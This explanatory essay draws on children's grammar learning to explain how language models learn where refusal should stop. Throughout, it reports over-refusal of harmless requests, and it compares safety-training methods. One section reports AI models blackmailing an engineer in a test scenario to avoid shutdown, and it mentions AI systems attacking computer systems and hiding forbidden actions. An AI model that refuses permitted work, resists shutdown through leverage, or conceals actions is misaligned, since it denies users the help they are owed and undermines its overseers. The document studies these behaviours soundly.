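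The learner also has to consider how plausible each category was beforehand. If the large category of requests started out 50 times as plausible as the small one, it would still be 5 times as plausible after one example. After two examples, the small category would be twice as plausible as the large one, and after three, 20 times. Such a learner overgeneralizes at first, then narrows its generalization without anyone correcting it. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, argue that this pattern appears in any learner that balances simplicity against fit to the data.

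A model may learn the wrong rule for refusals because that rule is simpler than the right one. Wang and McCoy (2024) found in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* that language models learned logically simple concepts from examples in a prompt more successfully than complicated ones. "Refuse anything that mentions killing" is a simpler rule than "refuse requests to harm people", which requires judging what the user wants.

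### Four rules that fit three refusals

These two rules overlap, but neither contains the other. A request for help breaking somebody's arm fits only the rule about harm, and a question about killing weeds fits only the rule about killing. The table uses invented sizes for these rules and two others. All four rules start out equally plausible, and the table applies the size principle to three refused requests about killing people, then to a fourth refused request, about breaking an arm.

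| Rule | Types of request covered | Probability after three refusals | Probability after the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse requests to kill people | 10 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Refuse requests to harm people | 40 | 1.5% | 99.1% |
| Refuse anything that mentions killing | 100 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Refuse requests that do either of the last two | 130 | 0.04% | 0.9% |

After three refusals, the learner has almost ruled out refusing questions about weeds, even though it has never seen one answered. But the same reasoning has also led it to a refusal rule that is too narrow, so it would help someone break an arm. A fourth refusal corrects this because it differs from the first three. A learner of this kind therefore needs varied harmful examples more than it needs harmless ones.

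### Who chose the examples

This assumes that the examples came at random from the category itself, which psychologists call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, somebody picks items without regard to the category, and the learner learns only their labels. The label "refuse" on a request about killing people is then equally likely under every rule that covers that request, however many other requests the rule covers.

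People can reason in either way. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults a small artificial language with four verbs. One verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in a second order, which two of the other three verbs allowed. Some participants heard the correct sentences from an adult speaker of the language and the incorrect ones from a child. Others judged whether each of the same sentences was correct and then learned whether they were right. The first group overwhelmingly rejected the verb in the missing order, while most of the second group accepted it.

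An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, compares the two kinds of learning to two approaches in machine learning. A generative model learns which examples are likely to occur, so it can also learn from their absence. A discriminative model learns only which label goes with each example. Safety tuning is usually closer to the second approach, because it changes how probable a response is for a given request and doesn't teach the model which requests to expect. If so, the absence of refusals for questions about weeds doesn't directly teach the model to answer those questions.

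A learner that notices missing examples should also take into account why they are missing. In an experiment in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), students played scientists on an unexplored island and saw 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Some students learned that the expedition had only had time to sample small birds, and others that it had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium. The second group was less willing to believe that other animals had plaxium, since an owl or lizard with plaxium could have appeared in their sample and none did.

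A second experiment replaced the birds with rocks on an imaginary planet. Two rocks were too few to produce a clear difference between the groups, but six or twelve were enough. This difference should shrink if large rocks are rare, because their absence from a sample then means less. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 789 people and found no clear sign that the difference shrank.

Safety examples are more like the birds from the expedition that sampled only small ones. Curators choose them, often because they are clear-cut and reviewers will agree about them. Suppose curators collect only requests to kill people, which make up 10 types in the table above. Only those 10 types can enter the data, so each example has a probability of 1/10 under all four rules. The odds between the rules therefore stay even, however many examples the curators collect.

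Other methods of selection leave different gaps. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues kept only the requests that a model had answered unsafely, so a harmful request could be missing because the model already refused it. Variety is also hard to interpret without knowing how the examples were chosen. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) found that people generalize more broadly from varied examples than from similar ones only if they think a helpful person chose the examples.

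Explicit counterexamples can fill gaps left by selective sampling. In the bird experiment, some students also saw five other animals without plaxium. This sharply reduced generalization among students who thought the expedition had sampled only small birds. It had no clear effect on those who thought the expedition had screened for plaxium. They had already drawn much the same conclusion from the absence of other animals. By analogy, matched harmless examples should help most when the gap in a training set comes from the curators' choices, because the set then contains no other evidence of where refusal stops.

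### Learning how cautious to be

A learner can also discover how much to infer from a single example. Perfors and colleagues explain this with bags of marbles. If someone has opened many bags and found that each was either all black or all white, they can draw one black marble from a new bag and predict that the rest are black. If the earlier bags were mixed, one marble would be little help in predicting the others. In language, the bags are verbs and the marbles are constructions.

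Their model reproduces an experiment by Elizabeth Wonnacott, Elissa Newport and Michael Tanenhaus, who taught adults one of two artificial languages, each with eight verbs and two constructions. In both languages, one construction was seven times as common as the other. In the Generalist language, every verb appeared in both constructions. In the Lexicalist language, seven verbs appeared only in the common construction and one only in the rare one. Participants then heard a new verb in only one construction. Those who had learned the Generalist language readily used the new verb in both constructions, while those who had learned the Lexicalist language mostly kept to the one they had heard.

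Perfors and colleagues' model is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns about individual verbs and about verbs in general at the same time. Let b be the overall share of sentences that use the common construction, here 87.5%, and let a measure how closely individual verbs follow that share. After hearing a new verb once, in the rare construction, the learner expects to hear it next in the common one with probability

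a × b / (a + 1).

The probability is 87% if a is 100, as it might be after learning the Generalist language, but only 8% if a is 0.1, as it might be after learning the Lexicalist language. The model estimates a and b from the sentences it receives, so nobody has to set its level of caution by hand.

The researchers also trained an extended version of the model, which could sort verbs into classes, on the dative sentences that adults had spoken to one American child. It overgeneralized rare verbs more than common ones, and overgeneralized less as it received more data. Learning about other verbs also reduced overgeneralization. The model overgeneralized a verb that appeared once in the full set of recordings less than a third as often as a verb that appeared once in the first two fifths.

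The model starts with a large advantage because the researchers told it which two constructions to compare. The linguist Steven Pinker had objected that a child can't treat every unheard sentence as forbidden, and that deciding which absences matter is nearly the whole problem. Perfors and colleagues accept that their model doesn't solve this part. The model also has no information about what constructions mean, so it can't distinguish entrenchment from preemption.

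Topics could take the place of verbs in learning refusals. Safety data may resemble the Lexicalist language, with every question about weapons refused and every question about recipes answered. Suppose 10% of all training requests are refused, and a learner sees a single refusal in a new topic. If earlier topics were nearly uniform, so that a is 0.1, its predicted probability of refusing the next request in that topic is 92%. If earlier topics contained both refusals and answers, so that a is 10, it is 18%.

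This suggests that matched examples in some topics could reduce over-refusal in others by teaching the model that topics are usually mixed. López-Ávila and colleagues' political boundary pairs didn't reduce refusals on XSTest, but they all came from one broad topic, and one mixed topic is weak evidence that others are mixed too. A better test would spread the same number of pairs over 20 topics and measure over-refusal in topics that had none.

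### How many exceptions a rule can survive

The linguist Charles Yang proposed a stricter way to decide when a pattern is general. Under his Tolerance Principle, speakers keep a rule that could apply to N items only if it has at most N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. A rule over 100 items can have about 22 exceptions, and a rule over 1,000 can have about 145, so the tolerated share falls from 22% to under 15%. The formula assumes that a speaker checks a list of memorized exceptions before applying a rule. Once that list gets too long, it is quicker to memorize every item and have no rule.

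The items are word types, so "walked" counts once even if it is heard a thousand times. English has roughly 120 irregular verbs, and a rule for adding "-ed" can tolerate that many if a speaker knows about 800 verbs in total. In French, most adjectives follow the noun, but Yang found 20 that come before it in speech to children. The rule can tolerate those 20 if there are about 80 ordinary adjectives, and Yang had found at least 120 ordinary ones halfway through the recordings.

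*Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence* (Yang, 2015) uses the principle, rather than preemption, to explain why people avoid "the asleep cat". Adjectives like "asleep" resemble location words such as "out" and "here", which also sound odd before a noun. Both can follow adverbs like "right" and "wide", as in "right here" and "wide awake", but nobody says "right nice". In 4.3 million words of recorded conversations with children, Yang found 12 adjectives of the "asleep" kind, eight of which appeared with such an adverb. The other four are within the limit of 12 / ln 12, or about 4.8, exceptions, so a child can treat the whole group like "out" and "here".

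Yang also argued that preemption would mislead children. Phrases like "the cat that's asleep" are rare in speech to children, with only 65 uses of any adjective in this pattern in about 180,000 utterances. Nine of the 12 adjectives like "asleep" never appeared in it. Eighteen adjectives appeared in the pattern but never before a noun, though 12 of them, including "careful", can go before one. Yang thought that Boyd and Goldberg's participants had simply applied what they already knew about words like "asleep".

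In *A-adjectives, statistical preemption, and the evidence*, Goldberg and Boyd (2015) replied that Yang's clue hardly exists. They searched 450 million words of American English for "right", "far", "well" and "straight" before adjectives like "asleep", and only "well aware" was common. Ordinary adjectives also appeared with these adverbs, as in "far better". Words for location can also go before nouns, as in "the outside world", so grouping "asleep" with them wouldn't explain why "asleep" can't.

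Their search left out "wide awake" and "fast asleep", both of which Yang had counted. Goldberg and Boyd's stronger objection is that five of Yang's 12 words, including "away" and "ahead", are words for location, not adjectives. That leaves seven adjectives, of which only three have the supporting adverbs. The four exceptions exceed the limit of 7 / ln 7, or 3.6, so the rule fails by Yang's own formula.

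Goldberg and Boyd defend preemption by pointing out that the relevant evidence includes any sentence used where "the asleep cat" would have suited the context, not just "the cat that's asleep." They agree that such evidence is sparse and that three-year-olds probably haven't heard enough of it. In a study they cite, children didn't clearly avoid phrases like "the asleep cat" until about the age of ten, which fits slow learning from rare evidence. Yang had found that young children never use such phrases, but a child may not have tried one yet. Goldberg and Boyd's reply weakens Yang's explanation considerably, though they don't measure how often children hear the evidence that preemption needs.

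The principle has better support from research on infants. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, some following a word-order rule and some breaking it. The infants learned the rule when there were five exceptions but not when there were six, which matches the formula's limit of 5.77.

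Friedman and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on sentences of invented words with a similar rule. The models often learned the rule even when it had more exceptions than the formula allows, and their accuracy showed no significant drop at the limit. Repetition also mattered, although under the principle it shouldn't. With four passes through the data, the models learned nothing from 4,000 sentences, but with ten passes they began to learn from 2,000. The test compared the rule with a word order that had never appeared in training, so a model could pass by recognizing a familiar order without treating it as the general rule. Even so, the results show no sign of a sharp limit like the one in infants.

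### What counts as one exception to a refusal rule?

It is fairly clear what counts as one verb, but not what counts as one request. Suppose a model is learning to refuse anything that mentions killing, and its data contain 14 refused requests that fit the rule and six answered ones that break it. With 20 items, the limit is 6.7 exceptions, so the rule holds. But if the 14 refusals are really seven requests, each worded in two ways, there are only 13 items. The limit is then 5.1, and the same six exceptions are too many. Neither way of counting is obviously right. The dispute over "asleep" depended on a similar choice, even though it concerned only 12 words.

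The size principle has a milder version of this problem. Splitting "requests to kill people" into 20 types instead of 10 changes the odds. But the principle requires only the probability of the examples under each rule, and somebody could estimate that from real requests without dividing them into types.

The Tolerance Principle also predicts that over-refusal will persist until the answered exceptions pass the limit, then suddenly collapse. Training on lookalikes usually reduces over-refusal without removing it, which is closer to the gradual learning in Friedman and colleagues' models. The principle's emphasis on types is more useful, since it implies that a model should learn more from ten different lookalikes than from one repeated ten times. In the Egida experiments, however, variety mattered less than the number of examples.

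### Do language models use the size principle?

Several researchers have tested how language models infer a category from examples in a prompt, without further training. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave five models the number game and a version with cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille could suggest Europe or the northern hemisphere. With a plain prompt, the models' preference for the smallest category mostly did not grow with more examples. Llama 3 answered yes for 85% of the numbers it was asked about, compared with 24% for people.

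The models often fell short because they did not recall the possible categories. GPT-4o had learned nearly all the relevant facts about numbers but made little use of them. When the prompt listed each number's properties, GPT-4o favoured small categories about as strongly as people did. The other models improved less consistently.

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), Bazigaran and Sohn reached a different result with OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. They compared both the model's and people's judgements with several versions of a Bayesian learner. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

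| Version of the learner | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Size principle, but no prior beliefs | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that relied on size alone matched o1-mini best. This would explain why o1-mini rarely generalized from one number, since the smallest category containing 43 contains only 43. People did generalize from one number, and the size principle didn't improve the match to their judgements here. That comparison is not decisive, because adjusting the full learner's prior beliefs brought its score for people down to 0.30.

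In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of five small models that had only been pretrained. They gave each model four members of a category, such as birds or prime numbers. They could predict much of the change in its activations by averaging its representations of the four words, then strengthening some features and weakening others. The same adjustment worked for categories they had left out when estimating it, so the models didn't seem to build a new list of candidate categories each time. An average of four examples doesn't encode the size of the category, so a model that works this way might still favour small categories, but it would not be applying the size principle directly.

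Results from people may therefore be a poor guide to models. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also found large differences in how people and models extend patterns based only on sentence form.

No published study appears to test whether models follow the size principle when training changes their parameters, as safety tuning does. The dose experiments give some indirect evidence that they don't. For a learner that follows the principle, each new refusal of a truly harmful request is further evidence that refusals are limited to harmful requests, so over-refusal should eventually fall. It rose instead in the experiments by Bianchi and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues, which fits a learner that only matches requests to responses.

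Those datasets covered many kinds of harm, though, so the extra examples may also have supported a broader rule. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 different refusals that all concern killing people, keeping the number of training steps the same. If the models trained on more examples refused fewer questions about killing weeds, they would be learning from the absence of refusals about killing anything else.

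## Learning the reason for a refusal

Gaps in the examples matter less to a learner that knows the reason for a rule. If a model has learned to refuse questions about killing people because somebody could die, it can tell that a question about killing weeds is different, even when its training data contain no such question. Steven Pinker similarly proposed that speakers use a verb's meaning to judge whether it fits a pattern. Applying his account to refusal is again an interpretation, but researchers have tested several ways of teaching models the reasons behind good behaviour.

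### Narrow classes of verbs

In his 1989 book *Learnability and Cognition*, Pinker proposed that speakers group verbs into narrow classes by meaning and learn which classes allow which patterns. "Roll", "bounce" and "slide" describe ways of moving, and all three can take an object, as in "She bounced the ball". "Laugh", "giggle" and "cry" describe things that people's own feelings make them do, and they can't be used this way. Some distinctions are very fine. "She threw him the box" is good English, but most speakers reject "She pulled him the box". Someone who throws a box lets go of it, while someone who pulls one keeps applying force.

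Sentence patterns have meanings too. "She bounced the ball" presents her as directly causing the ball to move. Nobody can make another person laugh that directly, because the other person has to find something funny. The meaning of "laugh" therefore doesn't fit the pattern. On this account, a child who says "Don't giggle me" is applying the pattern to too broad a class of verbs, and the errors stop as the child learns narrower classes.

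The best evidence comes from studies of invented verbs. *Verb argument structure overgeneralisations for the English intransitive and transitive constructions* (Bidgood, Pine and colleagues, 2021) cites four, all involving Ambridge, in which the verbs were given meanings that either suited a sentence pattern or didn't. Children preferred the patterns that suited the meaning. Adults seem to judge "tam", an invented verb for laughing, in the same way.

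Counting how often people use a verb can't explain these judgements, because "tam" is new and its counts for entrenchment and preemption are both zero. They would also be zero for an invented verb that meant rolling in a particular way, so a learner who only counted would treat the two verbs alike. A learner could borrow the counts for "laugh" and "giggle", but would first have to recognize from the meaning of "tam" that it belongs with them.

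Meaning doesn't explain everything either. "Disappear" and "vanish" mean nearly the same thing, yet children more readily accept "vanish", the rarer verb, with an object. Bidgood and colleagues point out that the invented-verb studies all found effects of frequency too. The theory must also explain how children discover which parts of a meaning matter. It isn't obvious from throwing and pulling a box that letting go of it matters and its weight doesn't.

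In their own study, Bidgood and colleagues asked children and adults to rate sentences with 120 verbs. Meaning, entrenchment and preemption all affected the ratings at every age. They then tried to prompt children aged five and six to make errors. Only preemption had a detectable effect, and only on errors like "The man laughed the girl". The researchers think that features of the task hid the other effects. So far, the evidence that meaning guides people's judgements is better than the evidence that it stops children from making errors.

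### An invented verb for a language model

Researchers could give a language model a similar test. In one conversation, they would tell it that to "flim" a neighbour means to secretly take money out of her account. In another, they would tell it that the word means to secretly put money into her account. They would then ask in both, "How do I flim my neighbour?" The definitions differ by only a few words, and no training example contains "flim", so the model can't rely on how often that word appeared with a refusal. If it has learned that it should refuse to help with theft because theft harms people, it should refuse the first request and help with the second.

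An explanation can also replace some extra examples. A refusal of "How do I kill a person?" is consistent with both a rule against any mention of killing and a rule against harming people. If the refusal adds that the act would end somebody's life, the first rule becomes much less plausible, even though the model has seen only one request. A model relying on the size principle alone would need several well-chosen refusals to narrow the rule this far.

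But the reasons for refusing won't settle every case, just as a verb's meaning doesn't always determine how it can be used. A developer's decision to refuse political persuasion, or to give drug doses in one product and not in another, depends partly on policy. A model that understood the harms involved would still need examples, or the policy itself, to learn what the developer had chosen.

### Removing the stock refusal

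Safety data often already contain reasons for refusals. In the dataset from Bianchi and colleagues' LLaMA experiments, 1,922 of 2,163 responses open with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explain it. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated these two parts to find out what models learn from each.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. Every version of the data used the same requests, but another model rewrote the safe responses to contain only the stock refusal, only the explanation, or both. Two further versions had explanations without a stock refusal. The explanations in one version named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", while those in the other referred vaguely to "this kind of behavior".

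The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered four sets of requests after training. For the harmless sets, the judge counted partial refusals and evasive answers as refusals.

| Safety responses in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
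| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation, vague | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation, naming the act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal raised the model's answer rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 39% to 71%, and naming the act raised it to 80%. The other three models followed the same pattern, as did smaller and larger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. The increase wasn't due to the explanations being longer than the stock refusals. When Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, about the length of a stock refusal, Llama 3.1 still answered 74% of the questions.

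Training on explanations alone made the models slightly less safe. Llama 3.1 answered 6% of MaliciousInstruct's harmful requests after this training, compared with 2% after training on refusals with explanations. Mistral's rate rose from zero to 6%, or to 8% when the explanations named the act. Some of this difference may be due to the judge, because Kim and Kim's second judge, GPT-5.1, found differences of no more than three percentage points between the two kinds of training. On four sets of harmful requests that included jailbreaks, the two gave almost the same results. Stock refusals alone gave the worst results in three of the four models.

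Kim and Kim also varied the number of safety examples while keeping the 1,024 ordinary ones. These are Llama 3.1's results on XSTest's harmless questions.

| Safety responses in training | 256 examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 32% | 24% | 16% |
| Stock refusal and explanation | 39% | 37% | 36% | 35% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 71% | 70% |

Extra safety examples made over-refusal much worse when they used only stock refusals, but made almost no difference when they used only explanations, even when safety examples outnumbered ordinary ones by two to one. At that ratio, Llama 3.1 trained with explanations answered none of the requests in MaliciousInstruct. The safety results were less steady in other models, and Mistral answered 12% of those requests after training on 512 explanations.

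### Reasons, or less repetition?

These gains don't prove that the models learned reasons. Removing the stock refusal also removed an opening that was nearly the same in every safety example, and Kim and Kim found that a fixed polite opening caused over-refusal too. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation, Llama 3.1 answered only 44% of XSTest's harmless questions, not much better than the 39% with stock refusals. When asked about a cracked pipe, the model thanked the user and recommended calling a plumber. It had apparently learned to respond to any request that looked risky with thanks and then a warning.

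Other changes to the opening also helped Llama 3.1. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the response raised its score from 39% to 60%, and replacing the stock refusal with 15 different wordings raised the score to 55%. The rewording made no difference for Gemma 2.

The stock refusal also seems to strengthen the link between refusing and particular words. Kim and Kim took the explanation-only data and restored the stock refusal in about 51 responses, all to requests containing the same alarming word. When the word was "shoot", Llama 3.1 answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Kim and Kim say that questions containing the other words were largely unaffected, but the share of "money" questions that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word they chose, so the refusals spread beyond the chosen word.

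Comparing the two kinds of explanation gives better evidence about reasons, since neither contained a stock refusal. In all four models, explanations that named the act did better than vague ones by 12 to 14 percentage points on XSTest. But phrases such as "this kind of behavior" may themselves have become a repeated formula.

A further experiment could separate the two possibilities by giving a specific but wrong reason for each refusal. For example, the response to a question about counterfeiting might say that counterfeiting money is wrong because it could start a fire. The wording would be as varied as before, and each response would still name the act. If models trained on wrong reasons did as well as models trained on the right ones, the benefit would come from the wording.

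Explanations helped even without training. Kim and Kim put a few examples of safe responses in a model's prompt. The model refused to explain how to kill a Python process when the examples contained stock refusals, but answered when they contained only explanations. A few examples can hardly have taught the model what "kill" means in computing, so it must already have had that knowledge, which the stock refusals apparently stopped it from using.

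### Training Claude on reasons

Anthropic has tested whether reasons carry over to situations much further from the training data, though its experiments concern misbehaviour by agents, not the refusal of users' requests. In 2025 it found that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

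Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the model behaving well in about 10,000 scenarios where it had a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The scenarios were much like those in three tests of misbehaviour, but the training only lowered the rate of misbehaviour on those tests from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses also showed good behaviour, but more of them explained it, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

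Training on a very different dataset produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text. In its conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude only gave advice. The tests required the model to act, with no user to advise, so it had to apply the same principles in a new role. In a broader automated check for misbehaviour, this model also did better than the models trained on test-like scenarios.

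The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view, which is Anthropic's description of Claude's character and how it should act. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. But rewriting probably improved the responses in several ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of giving better reasons.

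Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. The stories described the characters' decisions as well as their actions, and none was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught models the constitution's contents better than the same information rewritten as questions and answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related study summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching models the content of their specification improved how they generalized from later alignment training.

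As in the invented-verb studies, a count of similar cases can't explain these results, because the models behaved better in cases unlike anything in the new training data. But the tests measured misbehaviour, and a model could pass them by becoming more cautious about everything, so they don't show whether learning reasons also prevents needless refusals.

The benefits may be narrower than the blackmail results suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from its training. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other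 AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. This is consistent with the finding that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but it suggests that training on reasons has not solved the wider problem, since Anthropic had used these methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

### Reading the policy before answering

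OpenAI introduced a more direct way to teach reasons in 2024. Its method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it responds. OpenAI used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, outline how the first stage works:

1. Developers take a request, add the relevant part of the policy, and tell a reasoning model to consult it.
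2. The model writes out its reasoning, decides whether to comply or refuse, and responds.
3. A second model, which also has the policy, checks the response. The developers discard unsafe ones.
4. The developers remove the policy from the request and train the model to produce the same reasoning and response without it.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing when it should. Here the reasons come before the response. In the usual safety data they follow a stock refusal, so they can't affect the decision to refuse.

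Reasoning about a policy doesn't help much if the policy uses the wrong criterion. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. One sounded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full. The other began by asking how to light the material, and o3 refused outright, citing the rule against helping with weapons. The details would have been equally useful to a criminal either way. The model had tried to infer the user's intention from wording that contained little information about it.

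### Scoring the response instead of the request

OpenAI's next method, safe completions, focuses on how much harm a response could do. Yuan and colleagues describe its use in GPT-5, released in August 2025. The first stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the model can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer.

In the second stage, the model produces responses and a reward model scores each one for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The final reward is

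r = h × s.

Useful alternatives and well-explained refusals count as helpful, so a response can score well without doing what the user asked. The following are invented scores for responses to the question "How do I get into my neighbour's flat while she's away?"

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hints about weak locks | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
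| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Suggestion to ask her for a key | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Here, each response the model tries gets its own score, whereas direct preference optimization only compares pairs of responses. The same formula also penalizes over-refusal, because every ordinary answer to a harmless question has a safety score of 1 and the reward then depends on helpfulness.

However, the formula can reward a less safe response more than a safer one. In the example, the hints earn twice as much as the flat refusal, so a model that never tried suggesting the key could learn to give hints. How well the method works depends on whether the model can find a good alternative and whether the safety score falls steeply enough for mildly harmful responses.

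OpenAI changed its policy to match. It used to judge requests about crime by whether they sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It now considers whether the response would make the crime materially easier to commit, so a model may describe common methods of car theft in general terms. A user's stated intention still matters. If somebody says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it could give to others.

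Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained with refusals and the other with safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those models differ in many other ways. They tested both pairs on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe completions made responses to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on ambiguous requests and ten on malicious ones.

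People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also judged responses to 2,000 requests, most of them about illegal behaviour. "More helpful" is the share of direct comparisons each model won, excluding ties.

| Model | Responses judged safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

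When the models trained with safe completions gave unsafe responses, those responses were usually less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled comparison, the two versions were equally safe on these requests, but the one trained with safe completions was more helpful.

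The automatic helpfulness scores range from 1 to 4, with 1 for a flat refusal and 2 for a refusal with safety advice. The largest gain in the controlled comparison, more than a full point, was on malicious requests, and much of it probably came from better refusals. Better refusals may be worth having, but they don't show that the model answers more harmless questions. The controlled model also became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

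### A partial answer as a third option

Safe completions are an alternative to both full answers and refusals. A partial answer responds to the same request, so it could preempt both, as "She made him laugh" may preempt "She laughed him". For an ambiguous chemistry question, a general explanation may be better than detailed instructions or a flat refusal, and each time the model gives that explanation, the other two responses become less likely.

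Competition of this kind is partly built into the training, because reinforcement learning shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards and away from the others. Whether the model extends the choice correctly to new requests needs testing. The results from Yuan and colleagues fit this idea. Failures were less severe, which suggests that partial answers replaced some full ones, and responses were more helpful, which suggests that partial answers also replaced some refusals.

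The evidence isn't conclusive, because the controlled comparison changed both the reward and the example responses. A better test would use the same reward for two models but leave partial answers out of one model's examples. Researchers would count full answers, partial answers and refusals separately for harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests. If partial answers compete with both full answers and refusals, the model whose examples included them should give fewer of both to ambiguous requests, with little difference on harmless and malicious ones.

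A model could also learn to give partial answers too widely. Training on a cautious overview of lock-picking may make it more likely to give a cautious overview of how to change a lock, when the user needs exact steps. Many tests would miss this less obvious form of over-refusal. Kim and Kim found that a lenient judge counted 81% of one model's responses to XSTest's harmless questions as answers. A stricter judge, which excluded evasive and partial answers, counted 71%, and human readers counted 74%. One model, asked how to shoot a goal in football, apologized for having no physical abilities before offering some tips.

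With three options, a model also has to learn two boundaries instead of one. It has to tell when a full answer would be too detailed and when even a general answer would do harm. Mistakes at either boundary may matter less, because an overview falls between a full answer and a refusal. GPT-5's failures were less severe, which is consistent with this, but for a user who needs an exact dose or a working command, an overview may be no more useful than a refusal.

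*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that steers the model towards refusals with explanations and constructive alternatives, rather than treating a constructive response as a separate option. This could make a correct refusal more useful, but the method leaves the refusal boundary where it is, so a user whose harmless question falls on the wrong side would still not get an answer.

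## Where refusal fails to carry over

A constructive refusal is only useful if the model recognizes that a request calls for one. A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request may still answer it when, for example, the request is in a different language or the model has software tools to use. Young children make a similar mistake with new verbs.

### Children who are too careful

Undergeneralization means failing to extend a learned pattern to cases it covers. Tomasello and Brooks (1998), in *Young Children's earliest transitive and intransitive constructions*, taught invented verbs to 16 two-year-olds and 16 children aged two and a half. The children heard one verb only in sentences like "The sock is tamming", while an animal made the sock "tam". The experimenter then asked what the animal was doing, which invites an answer like "He's tamming the car". Only one of the younger children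 and three of the older ones gave such an answer. Nearly all the children used an object with another invented verb that they had already heard with an object.

Children under two readily put new nouns into new sentences, so shyness about new words doesn't explain their caution with verbs. Children show the same caution in everyday speech. Tomasello found that his daughter, in her second year, used "cut" in only one simple pattern while she used "draw" in several.

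By about three, some children are more flexible. Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *Young children learn to produce passives with nonce verbs*, taught children new verbs in either active or passive sentences, then asked questions that invited the other pattern. The children usually answered in the pattern they had heard. In a second study, which primed both patterns beforehand, about 40% of the children, who were almost three, put a verb they had learned in the active into the passive, and 35% did the reverse.

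A learner this cautious doesn't have to unlearn overly broad rules. It soon corrects its mistakes by hearing ordinary speech, as with the child who thought "give" always needed "to". Until then, the child can't use correct sentences that leave out "to", and nobody is likely to notice because the child doesn't say anything wrong.

Brooks and Tomasello (1999), in *How Children Constrain Their Argument Structure Constructions*, found that verb meaning and preemption limited children's errors from age four and a half, but not at two and a half. Restrictions on a pattern seem to matter only later, perhaps because the younger children did not yet have a general pattern to restrict.

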